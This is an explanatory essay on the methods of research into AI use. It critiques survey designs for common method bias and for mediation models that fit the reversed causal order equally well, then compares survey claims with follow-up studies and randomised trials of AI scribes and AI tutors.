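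This assumption is pessimistic. Podsakoff and colleagues note that method effects differ between items and can also lower a correlation. In the nurses' survey, nine of the 32 attitude items were reverse-scored, so agreeing with them lowered the total, which partly offsets a tendency to agree. Reverse-scoring does not correct for nurses who answer to make a good impression.

Some researchers think the problem is exaggerated. The simulations in *Common methods variance detection in business research* (2016) suggest that method effects must be fairly large before they bias true relationships, partly because random error weakens correlations and so offsets some of the inflation. With the average shares above, a true correlation of 0.40 between two single items would appear as 0.41 × 0.40 + 0.24, or about 0.40. But a true correlation of zero would appear as 0.24, because there is no correlation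 for random error to weaken, so the argument is more reassuring about strong relationships than about weak ones.

### Why Harman's test cannot rule it out

Researchers often check for common method bias with Harman's single-factor test. They run a factor analysis, which looks for common patterns in the answers, on all the items and see how much of the variation the first factor explains. If the share is below a threshold, often 40%, they conclude that the bias is not serious. Karakaya Suzan and colleagues got 17.6% and write in their methods section that the bias was unlikely to affect their findings substantially, but in their limitations section they write that the test "cannot rule out common method bias".

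The second statement is right, as a hypothetical survey with four ten-item scales shows. The scales measure unrelated concepts, but one shared tendency accounts for 24% of the variation in every item, and the item's own concept accounts for another 41%. The first factor explains about 35% of the variation, so the survey passes the test, even though every correlation between the scales comes from the shared tendency. With ten such scales, the first factor's share falls to 28%, but the bias stays the same.

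Huynh and Chin (2026), in *Zombie Diagnostic Tests that Refuse to Die*, also found in simulations that the test's result depends on how many concepts are measured, how reliable the items are and how strongly the concepts correlate. In the information systems literature they reviewed, the test had never detected the bias. Howard and colleagues reviewed 1,619 sources and found that the first factor explained about as much variance in studies with several sources or several rounds as in studies with one, although a working test should have distinguished between these designs. Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters, in *The biasing effect of common method variance*, likewise reject the belief that the test easily identifies the problem.

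*Problematic social media use and academic burnout among university students*, a survey on another subject, reports the test better. Its first factor explained 33% of the variance. The researchers take this to mean that no single factor dominated, but they accept that shared method effects may have inflated their results.

### What reduces the bias

Improving the study design helps more than running a statistical test afterwards. The strongest option is to measure an outcome that doesn't depend on the respondent's opinion, such as performance on an observed clinical task. Boruga and colleagues measured AI literacy with a quiz on topics such as overfitting and data leakage, where a tendency to agree with survey statements won't raise a respondent's score.

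Ratings from a second source also help. A supervisor could rate each nurse's competence, and the nurse's colleagues could rate their ward's support for innovation. Karakaya Suzan et al. could not compare colleagues' ratings in this way because they protected the nurses' anonymity by not collecting hospital names.

Researchers can also separate the questions in time. In *On the efficacy of psychological separation*, an unrelated task of at least 7.5 minutes between two sets of questions weakened several correlations about as much as a longer gap or a second source did. Most online surveys could include such a task. It can reduce the influence of a passing mood or of a wish to match earlier answers, but people who tend to agree with statements will still do so after the break.

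### Mediation, step by step

A mediation model splits an association into a direct path and a path through a third variable, the mediator. Karakaya Suzan and colleagues tested whether support for innovation mediates the link between nurses' attitudes to AI and their self-rated competence.

1. **Path *a*.** They used attitude to predict support for innovation. Each extra attitude point went with 0.479 more points of support.
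2. **Path *b*.** They used attitude and support together to predict competence. Among nurses with the same attitude, each extra point of support went with 0.241 more points of competence.
3. **Direct path.** In the same regression, each extra attitude point went with 0.910 more points of competence among nurses who reported equal support.
4. **Indirect effect.** This is *a* × *b*, or 0.479 × 0.241 = 0.116. Adding the direct path gives the total association of 1.026.
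5. **Uncertainty.** They drew 5,000 new samples from the 233 nurses, with some nurses appearing several times and others not at all, and recalculated *ab* each time. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.048 to 0.188.

After adjustment for age, experience, AI training and several other characteristics, the indirect effect fell to 0.070, with an interval from 0.017 to 0.145. The intervals exclude zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But an "indirect effect" is only the product of two associations, and calculating it doesn't test the assumed direction of cause and effect.

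### The same answers with the arrows reversed

With all variables measured in standard deviations, anyone can recalculate a simple mediation model from three correlations. If *X* is the first variable, *M* the mediator and *Y* the outcome, path *a* is the correlation between *X* and *M*, and

b = (r_MY − r_XM × r_XY) / (1 − r_XM²)

In the nurses' survey, attitude and competence correlated at 0.65, and support for innovation correlated at 0.42 with each. A mediation model using these three correlations yields an indirect effect whichever order the variables are placed in.

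| Assumed order | Indirect effect | Share of total association |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude → support → competence | 0.07 | 12% |
| Competence → support → attitude | 0.07 | 12% |
| Support → attitude → competence | 0.24 | 58% |
| Competence → attitude → support | 0.17 | 39% |

The first two rows are identical, so the data fit the published causal order and its reverse equally well. In the reverse order, competent nurses get on better with their managers, see more support for innovation and therefore have a more positive attitude to AI. All four models reproduce the three correlations exactly, because each has as many paths as there are correlations, so tests of fit cannot distinguish between them. The largest share even belongs to a model in which attitude is the mediator.

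Common method bias can also make mediation appear where there is none. Suppose three scales measure unrelated things but correlate at 0.35 only because some people tend to agree with any statement. Path *a* is then 0.35, path *b* is 0.26 and the indirect effect is 0.09, slightly more than the nurses' 0.07. With 233 people, an indirect effect of 0.09 would almost certainly be statistically significant.

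### Mediation that never happens over time

A model built on a single survey can be right that the first variable affects the outcome and still be wrong about what mediates the effect. The psychologists Scott Maxwell and David Cole showed in 2007 that data collected at one time can give badly biased estimates of a process that unfolds over time. In later work with Melissa Mitchell, they showed that a variable that looks like a strong mediator in such data may not be a mediator at all.

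In an invented example, AI use in one year leads people to hand more mental work to devices the next year (cognitive offloading) and also lowers their critical thinking. Both effects are 0.6 standard deviations, and offloading itself has no effect on critical thinking. People change their habits a little, so AI use this year correlates at 0.7 with AI use last year.

A survey this year would find a correlation of 0.42 between AI use and offloading (0.7 × 0.6), −0.42 between AI use and thinking, and −0.36 between offloading and thinking (0.6 × −0.6). The formula gives a path *b* of −0.22 and an indirect effect of −0.09. Offloading would appear to explain over a fifth of the link between AI use and thinking, when it explains none of it. This happens because offloading contains information about last year's AI use that the question about this year doesn't capture. If the model included last year's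 AI use instead of this year's, path *b* would be exactly zero.

### AI use and critical thinking

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, proposes the same chain, in which AI use leads to cognitive offloading and offloading weakens critical thinking. Gerlich surveyed 666 people in the UK, recruited through social media, and interviewed 50 of them. The survey used a convenience sample, and 48% of respondents had a doctorate.

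The total association between AI use and critical thinking was −0.42, of which −0.25 was mediated by offloading and −0.17 was direct. Gerlich refers to "critical thinking scores, as measured by comprehensive assessments" like the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, which has 50 items, half of them open-ended tasks. In place of such tasks, the published questionnaire has eight self-ratings, such as how often people compare sources and how confident they are that they can spot fake news.

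Four of the eight items concern information or recommendations from AI tools, such as whether respondents question the assumptions behind them. People who distrust AI will probably say that they do, and will also use it less, so the negative link may partly reflect distrust of AI. A wish to appear independent-minded could also produce the link, because people with that wish would report relying little on AI and checking a lot. A general tendency to agree with survey items can't explain it, since that would raise both scores.

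The offloading questions are also broad. They ask about search engines, smartphones and whether technology has made finding information faster, but none mentions AI. The article gives two different sets of correlations for the three main variables without explaining why they differ.

| | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|
| AI use and offloading | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| AI use and critical thinking | −0.49 | −0.68 |
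| Offloading and critical thinking | −0.48 | −0.75 |
| Share of the link through offloading, calculated from these | 38% | 57% |

The published share is 60% (0.25/0.42), close to the share in the second column. If the arrows are reversed, so that people who think less critically offload more and therefore use more AI, the share in the second column is 53%.

The journal corrected the article in September 2025 because one table duplicated another. According to Gerlich's *Correction* (2025), the conclusions are unaffected. However, the corrected article still has the same figures for education and gender in its analysis of critical thinking as in its analysis of "deep thinking activities", a single question about habits such as reading and solving puzzles. Two different outcomes should not produce identical figures. Gerlich also describes the critical thinking table as showing differences by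 level of AI use, but the table has no row for AI use.

Some interviewees worried that they were losing the ability to think for themselves. These worries are also self-reports, so they don't show that anyone's thinking got worse.

### From the limitations to the recommendations

Readers can learn a lot by comparing an article's title, conclusion and limitations paragraph.

| | Title | Conclusion | Limitations | Advice |
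|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerlich | "Impacts" | AI tools may reduce deep, reflective thinking | Self-report and possible sample bias | Educational interventions |
| Karakaya Suzan and colleagues | "Mediating and Moderating Roles" | Associations that do not support causal conclusions | Time order, selection, self-report and common method bias | AI literacy and support for innovation, to be evaluated first |
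| Alrashed and Alsaheil | "Factors influencing" adoption | Organisational factors best explain limited use | Associations are not evidence of causal effect | Support, training and governance |

Gerlich's limitations paragraph doesn't mention that the survey can't establish direction, although the suggestions for future research include experiments that could supply causal evidence. Elsewhere, Gerlich writes that "high AI tool usage negatively impacts critical thinking, primarily mediated through cognitive offloading". A version that fits the data would be:

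In an online convenience sample of 666 people in the UK, those who reported using AI tools more often also reported checking and questioning information less and relying more on digital devices. The survey did not test how well people think. It cannot show whether AI use changes these habits, the habits affect AI use, or something else explains both.

Karakaya Suzan and colleagues are the most careful of the three, and ask that their advice be tested against objective outcomes before anyone assumes it works. Even so, a summary box near the start of their article describes competence as "shaped by" the interaction between individuals and organisations. This refers to their finding that each extra point of creative confidence went with 4.5 more points of self-rated competence where support for innovation was low, but only 1.4 where it was high.

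That pattern may simply reflect high scores overall. The average competence score was 105 out of a possible 126, so confident nurses in supportive hospitals had little room to score higher. *Interaction Effects May Indeed Be Artifacts of Common Method Variance* (2026) also disputes many researchers' belief that common method bias cannot create such interactions.

Alrashed and Alsaheil are the most explicit that their study is not causal evidence, yet they write that three recommendations "follow directly from the findings". The first is to strengthen institutional support for nurses and allied health professionals because, they say, it directly predicted intention in exactly these groups. In their regression, support predicted intention for nurses and administrators, but the coefficient for allied health professionals was 0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.16).

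The researchers did not test whether better support from organisations goes with more use of AI, and the averages for the four professions give little sign that it does. They still conclude that health workers are willing to use AI and that organisations hold them back, because 72% intended to use it but only 51% had ever done so. Their regressions explain intention, which they say isn't the problem.

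| Group | Had ever used medical AI | Average rating of facilitating conditions (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 67% | 3.02 |
| Administrators | 61% | 3.54 |
| Nurses | 40% | 3.38 |
| Allied health professionals | 39% | 3.03 |

In the table, physicians used AI most and rated the conditions for using it lowest, which is hard to reconcile with the confident claim that organisational barriers best explain the shortfall. This does not show that support is useless, because the professions differ in many other ways. Physicians may have more tasks that suit AI, for example, or use tools that their hospitals did not provide.

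This mismatch between findings and advice is common in health research. Noah Haber and colleagues reviewed articles from 18 leading journals in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (2022). In about 45% of cases, the recommendations implied more causality than the sentences describing the result. Replacing "affects" with "is associated with" therefore isn't enough if the recommendations still assume causation. For example, a recommendation to train staff in order to raise AI use assumes that training would raise it, however cautiously the authors describe their regression.

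### What these models can do

Path models can still show that a theory is wrong if the theory rules something out, such as a direct path between two variables. A three-variable model that includes every path can't fail, because it fits any set of correlations. But if support for innovation fully explained the link between nurses' attitudes and their competence, there would be no direct path between the two, and their correlation should be about 0.18, the product of their correlations with support (0.42 × 0.42). The actual correlation is 0.65, which clearly contradicts that theory unless measurement problems account for the difference.

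The Saudi survey allows a similar test. Under UTAUT, social influence should raise intention to use AI, but the coefficient was 0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.08. Among nurses it was −0.30, so those who felt more social pressure intended to use it less. Alrashed and Alsaheil nevertheless present their results as confirming the theory's core mechanism. The theory might still be right if colleagues raise intention by persuading people that AI is useful, because holding perceived usefulness constant would then remove that influence from the coefficient. A new survey could not easily settle this, but researchers could test it by having only some staff hear from enthusiastic colleagues.

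Testing whether one factor changes the link between two others requires enough people. Stoiacovici, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Public Health Practice*, predicted in advance that legal worries would weaken the link between knowing about AI and using it. Among 93 Romanian professionals, the link looked weaker in the more worried group, but the test for this interaction gave a p-value of 0.19. The study had only a 31% chance of detecting an interaction of the size it observed, and would have needed about 340 people for an 80% chance. The researchers rightly call the pattern exploratory.

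The models can also help hospitals decide what to try first. Perceived usefulness was the strongest predictor of intention in all four Saudi professions, and hospitals can demonstrate a tool on real tasks at little expense. A hospital group could randomly assign departments to receive either the software with a demonstration or the software alone, then compare their use in the logs. This would measure use directly instead of relying on self-ratings, and test for a causal effect instead of assuming one.

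## Checking survey findings against trials and follow-up studies

Randomised trials of AI scribes and AI tutors exist, as do studies that follow the same people before and after they get an AI tool. Each design rules out some explanations that a single survey leaves open.

| Design | What researchers compare | What this removes | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-sectional survey | Users and non-users at one time | Nothing, without further assumptions | Differences between the groups, reverse causation |
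| Before-and-after study | The same people, earlier and later | Lasting differences between people | Anything else that changed in the meantime |
| Adopters and non-adopters over time | The change in each group | Changes that affect both groups equally | Changes that affect only adopters or lead people to adopt |
| Randomised trial | Groups formed by chance | Systematic differences at the start | Dropout, low use, outcomes that participants judge themselves |

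### Before and after: burnout in six health systems

Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, followed clinicians at six US health systems who began using the AI scribe Abridge in 2024. Among the 186 clinicians who answered both surveys, burnout fell from 51.9% before they had the scribe to 38.8% after 30 days with it. Age or a generally gloomy outlook can't explain the fall, because both figures come from the same clinicians.

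The share of clinicians with burnout fell by about a quarter, from 51.9% to 38.8%. The researchers also describe this result as 74% lower odds of burnout, which sounds much larger. That figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.26, which applies to an individual clinician in the statistical model. The two percentages for the whole group give an odds ratio of 0.59.

There was no control group to show what would have happened without the scribe, but a national trend is an unlikely explanation. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reports that burnout among US physicians fell from 62.8% in 2021 to about 45% in 2023, which is less than 1 point a month.

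Regression to the mean is harder to dismiss. Clinicians may volunteer for help with their notes during an unusually bad month, and many would feel better a month later anyway. If *d* is how far the volunteers' first scores are above the average for all clinicians, in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation between scores a month apart,

expected fall without any treatment = (1 − r) × d

If *d* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.6, regression to the mean would lower scores by 0.12 standard deviations. That is about half the drop in the study, where the average burnout score fell from 4.59 to 4.12 on a 10-point scale, or about 0.23 standard deviations. These values of *d* and *r* are invented, but a before-and-after study without a control group can't rule them out.

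Dropout could also have exaggerated the improvement. Of 451 participants, 272 completed both surveys. If the others had started with the same level of burnout and not improved, burnout across all participants would have fallen by about 8 points (0.60 × 13.1) instead of 13.

The survey method may also have encouraged favourable answers. The surveys weren't anonymous, and the scribe's vendor sent them at five of the six health systems. Follow-up questions on topics such as workload and after-hours work began with the words "With Abridge", which invited clinicians to judge the product instead of describing their month. At follow-up, clinicians agreed more strongly that they could fit in an urgent extra patient, but when asked how many, they gave the same answer as before, about two.

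### Pooling several before-and-after studies

Gong and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies. They found 21 studies of clinical AI that measured workload or burnout with established questionnaires. For burnout among scribe users, they pooled three before-and-after studies with 502 clinicians, including the 186 from the six health systems. The pooled odds ratio was 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86).

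Pooling the studies reduces random error, but it doesn't make up for the lack of a control group. If volunteers in all three studies would have improved anyway, the pooled estimate overstates the benefit, just as the individual estimates do.

The confidence interval also describes only the average effect. A prediction interval estimates where the true effect would fall in a new setting, and here it runs from 0.06 to 3.82. In a hospital where half the clinicians are burnt out, an odds ratio of 0.47 would lower burnout to 32%, but the prediction interval corresponds to burnout rates from 6% to 79%. It is this wide mainly because three studies give little information about how much effects vary between hospitals. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the burnout evidence as low, partly because they suspect that studies with disappointing results are missing. The Hawaiian pilot by Harvey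 and colleagues, which is not in the pooled analysis, found no significant change in burnout even though clinicians felt much less rushed.

The studies behind each pooled figure are worth checking. Gong and colleagues present a separate result for work exhaustion as evidence about scribes, but one of the three studies behind it tested GPT-4 for managing clinicians' inboxes. *Beyond Time Saved* cites another meta-analysis, which pooled 14 studies and found that documentation workload fell by 0.71 standard deviations, but the results varied considerably and the studies were generally of low quality.

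### Adopters and non-adopters over time

Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, added the comparison group that the before-and-after studies lack. They analysed logs from 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems, 1,809 of whom got access to a scribe between June 2023 and August 2025. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from another:

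estimated effect = change among adopters − change among non-adopters

| Documentation time per 8 scheduled hours | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 2.68 hours | 2.57 hours | −0.11 hours |
| Non-adopters | 2.55 hours | 2.66 hours | +0.11 hours |

The difference between the two changes is 0.22 hours, or 13 minutes. The change among adopters alone was half of that. A control group can make a tool look better, as it does for the scribe here, because documentation was taking longer for non-adopters.

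The "after" averages in the table include months before many adopters had the scribe. The main analysis used each clinician's own starting date and adjusted for the number of visits, which gave a saving of 16.0 minutes (95% confidence interval 13.7 to 18.3), or about 10%. Adopters also had an estimated 0.49 more visits a week than they would have had without the scribe. Their visits fell from 28.2 to 26.8 a week, but non-adopters' visits fell further.

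The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the scribe, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Most of the monthly estimates from before adoption were compatible with this. The results were also similar when the researchers compared adopters only with clinicians who adopted the scribe later, which makes it less likely that differences between adopters and non-adopters explain them. But if some clinicians signed up because they were about to take over a departing colleague's patients, their workload would have changed at the same time as they got the scribe, and this would not show up in earlier trends.

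Logged work outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes per 8 scheduled hours, with an interval ranging from a 6.8-minute fall to a 0.5-minute rise. Clinicians in the six-system survey reported saving 0.9 hours a week, or about 11 minutes per working day. The units and the mix of products differ slightly, but the self-reported saving is again larger than the logged one.

Rotenstein and colleagues counted clinicians as adopters from the day they got access, whether or not they used the scribe. Those who used it for at least half their visits, about a third of adopters, saved 27 minutes. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, a summary from one of the five systems, highlights these heavy users in its subtitle. Other clinicians might not save 27 minutes by using the scribe more, because clinicians who find that it saves them time have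 the best reason to keep using it.

The same problem can arise for single visits. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a study at Stanford, attending physicians decided patient by patient whether to use the scribe. If physicians use it for patients with long histories but not for sprained ankles, visits with a scribe will have longer notes for reasons unrelated to the software.

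An earlier study, however, found no significant difference in use of the records system between 112 clinicians who used Microsoft's DAX Copilot in mid-2023 and 103 who did not, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Does AI make clinicians more efficient?* The software may have improved since, but the study was also small. If documentation times varied as much as in the five-system study and correlated at 0.8 between periods, the margin of error would have been about 18 minutes per 8 scheduled hours, so the study could easily have missed a saving of 16 minutes.

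### Randomised trials of scribes

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of two AI scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. The two-month trial began in November 2024.

| Change compared with usual care | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
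|---|---|---|
| Time in notes (from logs) | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Task load, scale 0–400 (from surveys) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion, scale 0–4 (from surveys) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

HealthDay's *Background AI Scribe Can Help Doctors During Patient Visits* reports that documentation time fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and by 18 seconds in the control group, whose physicians had no scribe. In a before-and-after study of the Nabla group alone, all 41 seconds would have looked like the software's effect, although the control group had a fall over two-fifths as large.

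Nabla's time saving was statistically significant and DAX Copilot's was not, which is only weak evidence that Nabla is the better product. The two savings differ by 7.8 percentage points, and the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points if the three groups were equally large and varied equally.

In the UCLA trial, physicians with DAX Copilot reported less strain although their time in notes barely changed. This fits the UCSF finding that perceived time savings bore little relation to logged ones. Randomisation gave the trial a proper comparison group, but the physicians knew which group they were in, so enthusiasm for the new tool, or disappointment at not getting it, could have affected their questionnaire answers.

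The trial's reductions in task load were 10% and 8% of the scale. In the six-system survey, a similar measure fell by 2.64 points on a 10-point scale, or roughly a quarter of the scale. Some of the difference may be due to the different product or to the survey's questions, which covered only note-writing. But we would also expect a difference like this if the survey, which had no control group, exaggerated the benefit.

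Another trial makes it more likely that part of the fall in burnout with Abridge was real. Afshar and colleagues used a stepped-wedge design, introducing the same product to 66 practitioners in a random order over 24 weeks, with those still waiting as the control group. Gong and colleagues report that a combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62). Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time also fell, by 0.36 hours (22 minutes) a day.

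A randomised trial can only show differences between the groups it compares. In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) randomly split 160 volunteers into two groups that went through two trial periods, to compare two scribes. This design works well for choosing between products, but a difference between the two scribes doesn't show how either compares with having none. The UCLA researchers also warn that results from one academic centre over a short period may not apply elsewhere, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

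### Being offered a tool and using it

Physicians in the UCLA trial used Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits, and the 9.5% saving is an average over all visits, including those where they didn't use it. This is an intention-to-treat effect, which compares everyone assigned to a tool with everyone assigned to work without it, whether or not they used it.

Suppose a school offers an AI tutor to 100 randomly chosen students and 20 of them use it. Each user gains 0.25 standard deviations and the other 80 gain nothing. The average gain is 0.20 × 0.25, or 0.05. Researchers see only the 0.05 and the uptake, so they work backwards:

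effect among users = effect of the offer / (share using it when offered − share using it when not offered)

With nobody in the control group using the tutor, this gives 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. A school deciding whether to buy the tutor needs the 0.05, because it can't assume that more students will use the tutor. The 0.25 is more relevant to a student who intends to use the tutor.

The calculation assumes that the offer affects results only through use of the tutor. If the offer also led teachers to reorganise their lessons, and this alone raised the average by 0.02, the effect among users would be (0.05 − 0.02)/0.20, or 0.15. If instead 10% of the control group found the tutor on their own, the denominator would be 0.10 and the effect among users 0.50. Dividing by 0.20 also turns a margin of error of 0.04 on the effect of the offer into one of 0.20 on the effect of use.

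Comparing the 20 users directly with the 80 non-users loses the benefit of randomisation, because the students chose whether to use the tutor. If the users were already 0.30 standard deviations ahead, they would finish 0.55 ahead, which is more than twice the tutor's true effect of 0.25.

For the UCLA physicians, dividing 9.5% by 0.295 gives a 32% saving in visits where they used the scribe (interval 6% to 58%). This assumes that those visits would otherwise have needed as much documentation as the rest, which may not be true when physicians choose when to use the scribe.

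### Trials of AI tutors

Google and its partner Fab AI tested a tutoring feature of Google's chatbot Gemini with 1,763 students at 12 schools in Sierra Leone (*Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). Within each school and grade, they randomly chose half of the mathematics classrooms to use Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Students worked in pairs, and teachers set the goals and led a discussion afterwards. The other classrooms had standard lessons, but their teachers received the same training. Google was testing its own product, so it helps that an outside organisation wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

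Students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49, because the researchers assigned whole classrooms, and classmates share a teacher and tend to have similar results. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between classrooms, 1,763 students in 48 classrooms provide about as much information as 390 students assigned individually. Some students also missed a test. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists 1,423 students in the balanced panel, 81% of those enrolled.

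The report also estimates that completing the intended 12 hours raised scores by 0.38, which is roughly the gain for all assigned students (0.26) divided by the share who reached 12 hours (0.69). This calculation assumes that a student with 11 hours gained nothing. The report also estimates a gain of 0.016 per hour, which comes to only 0.19 for 12 hours if every hour adds the same amount. The 0.26 doesn't depend on either assumption.

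Students who were already good at mathematics gained more. The effect rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation of earlier attainment, so a student one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo during daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with other practice software. Assignment to the programme raised scores by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and by 0.08 in the second year.

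Students leave remedial sessions when their results improve, and by the final term 40% of the sample had left. Oreopoulos and Low kept these students in the analysis. Comparing only the students still in the sessions would have excluded many of those the programme had helped most.

The second-year effect is 0.14 when scaled up to a full year of active participation. Sal Khan, who founded and runs Khan Academy, calls this the number to "anchor on" in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, and he explains that it is adjusted. But a school district should expect an effect closer to 0.08 across all the students it enrols.

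Neither number measures the effect of the AI tutor, because assigned students also did about 30 more minutes of practice a week on Khan Academy, and their gains were similar to those from the same platform without AI. Dividing 0.08 by the share of students who often used Khanmigo would be wrong, because the offer clearly produced gains in other ways too.

The message records from the second year show that asking students whether they have ever used AI can reveal little about how they use it. A survey would have found that 96% of students had used Khanmigo, but the median student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tutor is ready for a keen student but "most students don't use it that way". *Access is Not Enough* (2026)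 covers two trials of an AI literacy platform in which nearly half of the children working alone never used it, despite having dedicated time. The others averaged two to five minutes a week.

A trial in an econometrics course at a Chilean university tested the effect of encouraging students to use a course-specific AI assistant. Encouragement raised reported use but did not improve midterm results. Later guidance on how to learn with the assistant improved final exam results, which suggests that how students use a tool matters as well as whether they use it.

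An earlier trial suggests how a chatbot could harm learning. As Oreopoulos and Low describe it, Bastani and colleagues gave high school students unrestricted access to GPT-4, a model from 2023. The students solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam taken without it. A version limited to tutor-style guidance avoided the harm. Models are far better now, but students can still have them do the exercises.

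| Trial | Tool | Comparison | Effect of assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching with Gemini | Gemini in teacher-led lessons | Standard lessons | +0.26 in a mathematics test |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Khan Academy with Khanmigo | Usual remedial lessons, often with other software | +0.06 to +0.08 a year in a mathematics test |

Averaging these two effects would make little sense, because the tools, students and comparisons all differ. The comparison can matter as much as the tool. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial with 165 students at five UK schools, expert human tutors checked the AI's messages before sending them. Students who got these messages did at least as well as those tutored by humans alone. Human tutoring is a much higher standard than ordinary lessons, but the trial tested AI under expert supervision.

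### What surveys add to trials

Trials often create the uptake that they then measure. In Sierra Leone, the researchers trained the teachers, provided the devices and asked for 12 hours of use. They note that voluntary uptake of new educational tools is often around 5%. If only 5% of students used Gemini and the effect among users stayed at 0.38 (0.26/0.69), the average gain would be less than 0.02. A survey of schools that received the software without a research team, ideally combined with usage logs, could show whether normal uptake is closer to 5% or to the trial's level.

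Surveys can also detect AI use that a trial's organisers don't know about. Two-thirds of the hospitalists surveyed by Bagla and colleagues used AI that their hospital had not endorsed. If that hospital ran a trial of an official chatbot, many doctors in the control group would keep using their own. The trial would then measure the benefit of the official tool over private ones, and might show none even if both were useful. Asking the control group a few anonymous questions about AI use would reveal the problem.

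Trials miss people who don't volunteer and places that don't take part. Gong and colleagues note that the evidence of less burnout among scribe users comes from voluntary early adopters. Rotenstein and colleagues studied only academic centres, where clinicians averaged about 20 visits a week, and caution that results may differ in busier practices. With a good sampling frame, researchers can use a survey to measure how unusual the participants are and to ask the others why they don't take part. For example, some may refuse to record patients for privacy reasons, and evidence that the scribe saves 16 minutes won't persuade them.

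### Where surveys and trials agree

| Question | Surveys | Follow-up studies and trials | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do scribes make work feel easier? | Most users say so | Less reported strain in two trials | Yes, though the trials also use self-report |
| Do scribes save time on notes? | Most users say so, and some report hours a week | Modest average savings, with no clear change for one product | On direction, but not on size |
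| Do scribes reduce work outside hours? | Users report less | No significant change across five health systems | Not clearly |
| Does using a chatbot for schoolwork reduce learning? | Daily users score lower in PISA | Worse exam results with unrestricted GPT-4 | They point the same way, but the trial can't explain the size of the PISA gap |
| Do AI tutors improve results? | PISA asked about chatbots in general | Effects from +0.06 to +0.26 in two school trials | Not comparable |

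The last two rows concern different uses of AI, so neither is evidence against the other. The Sierra Leone result comes from teacher-led lessons, while the PISA result is that students who use chatbots daily have lower scores. To test the PISA finding directly, researchers would need to change how often students use ordinary chatbots for schoolwork. They could randomly assign some classes to write first drafts without AI for a term, use a short survey to check whether students complied, and then give every class the same test without AI.
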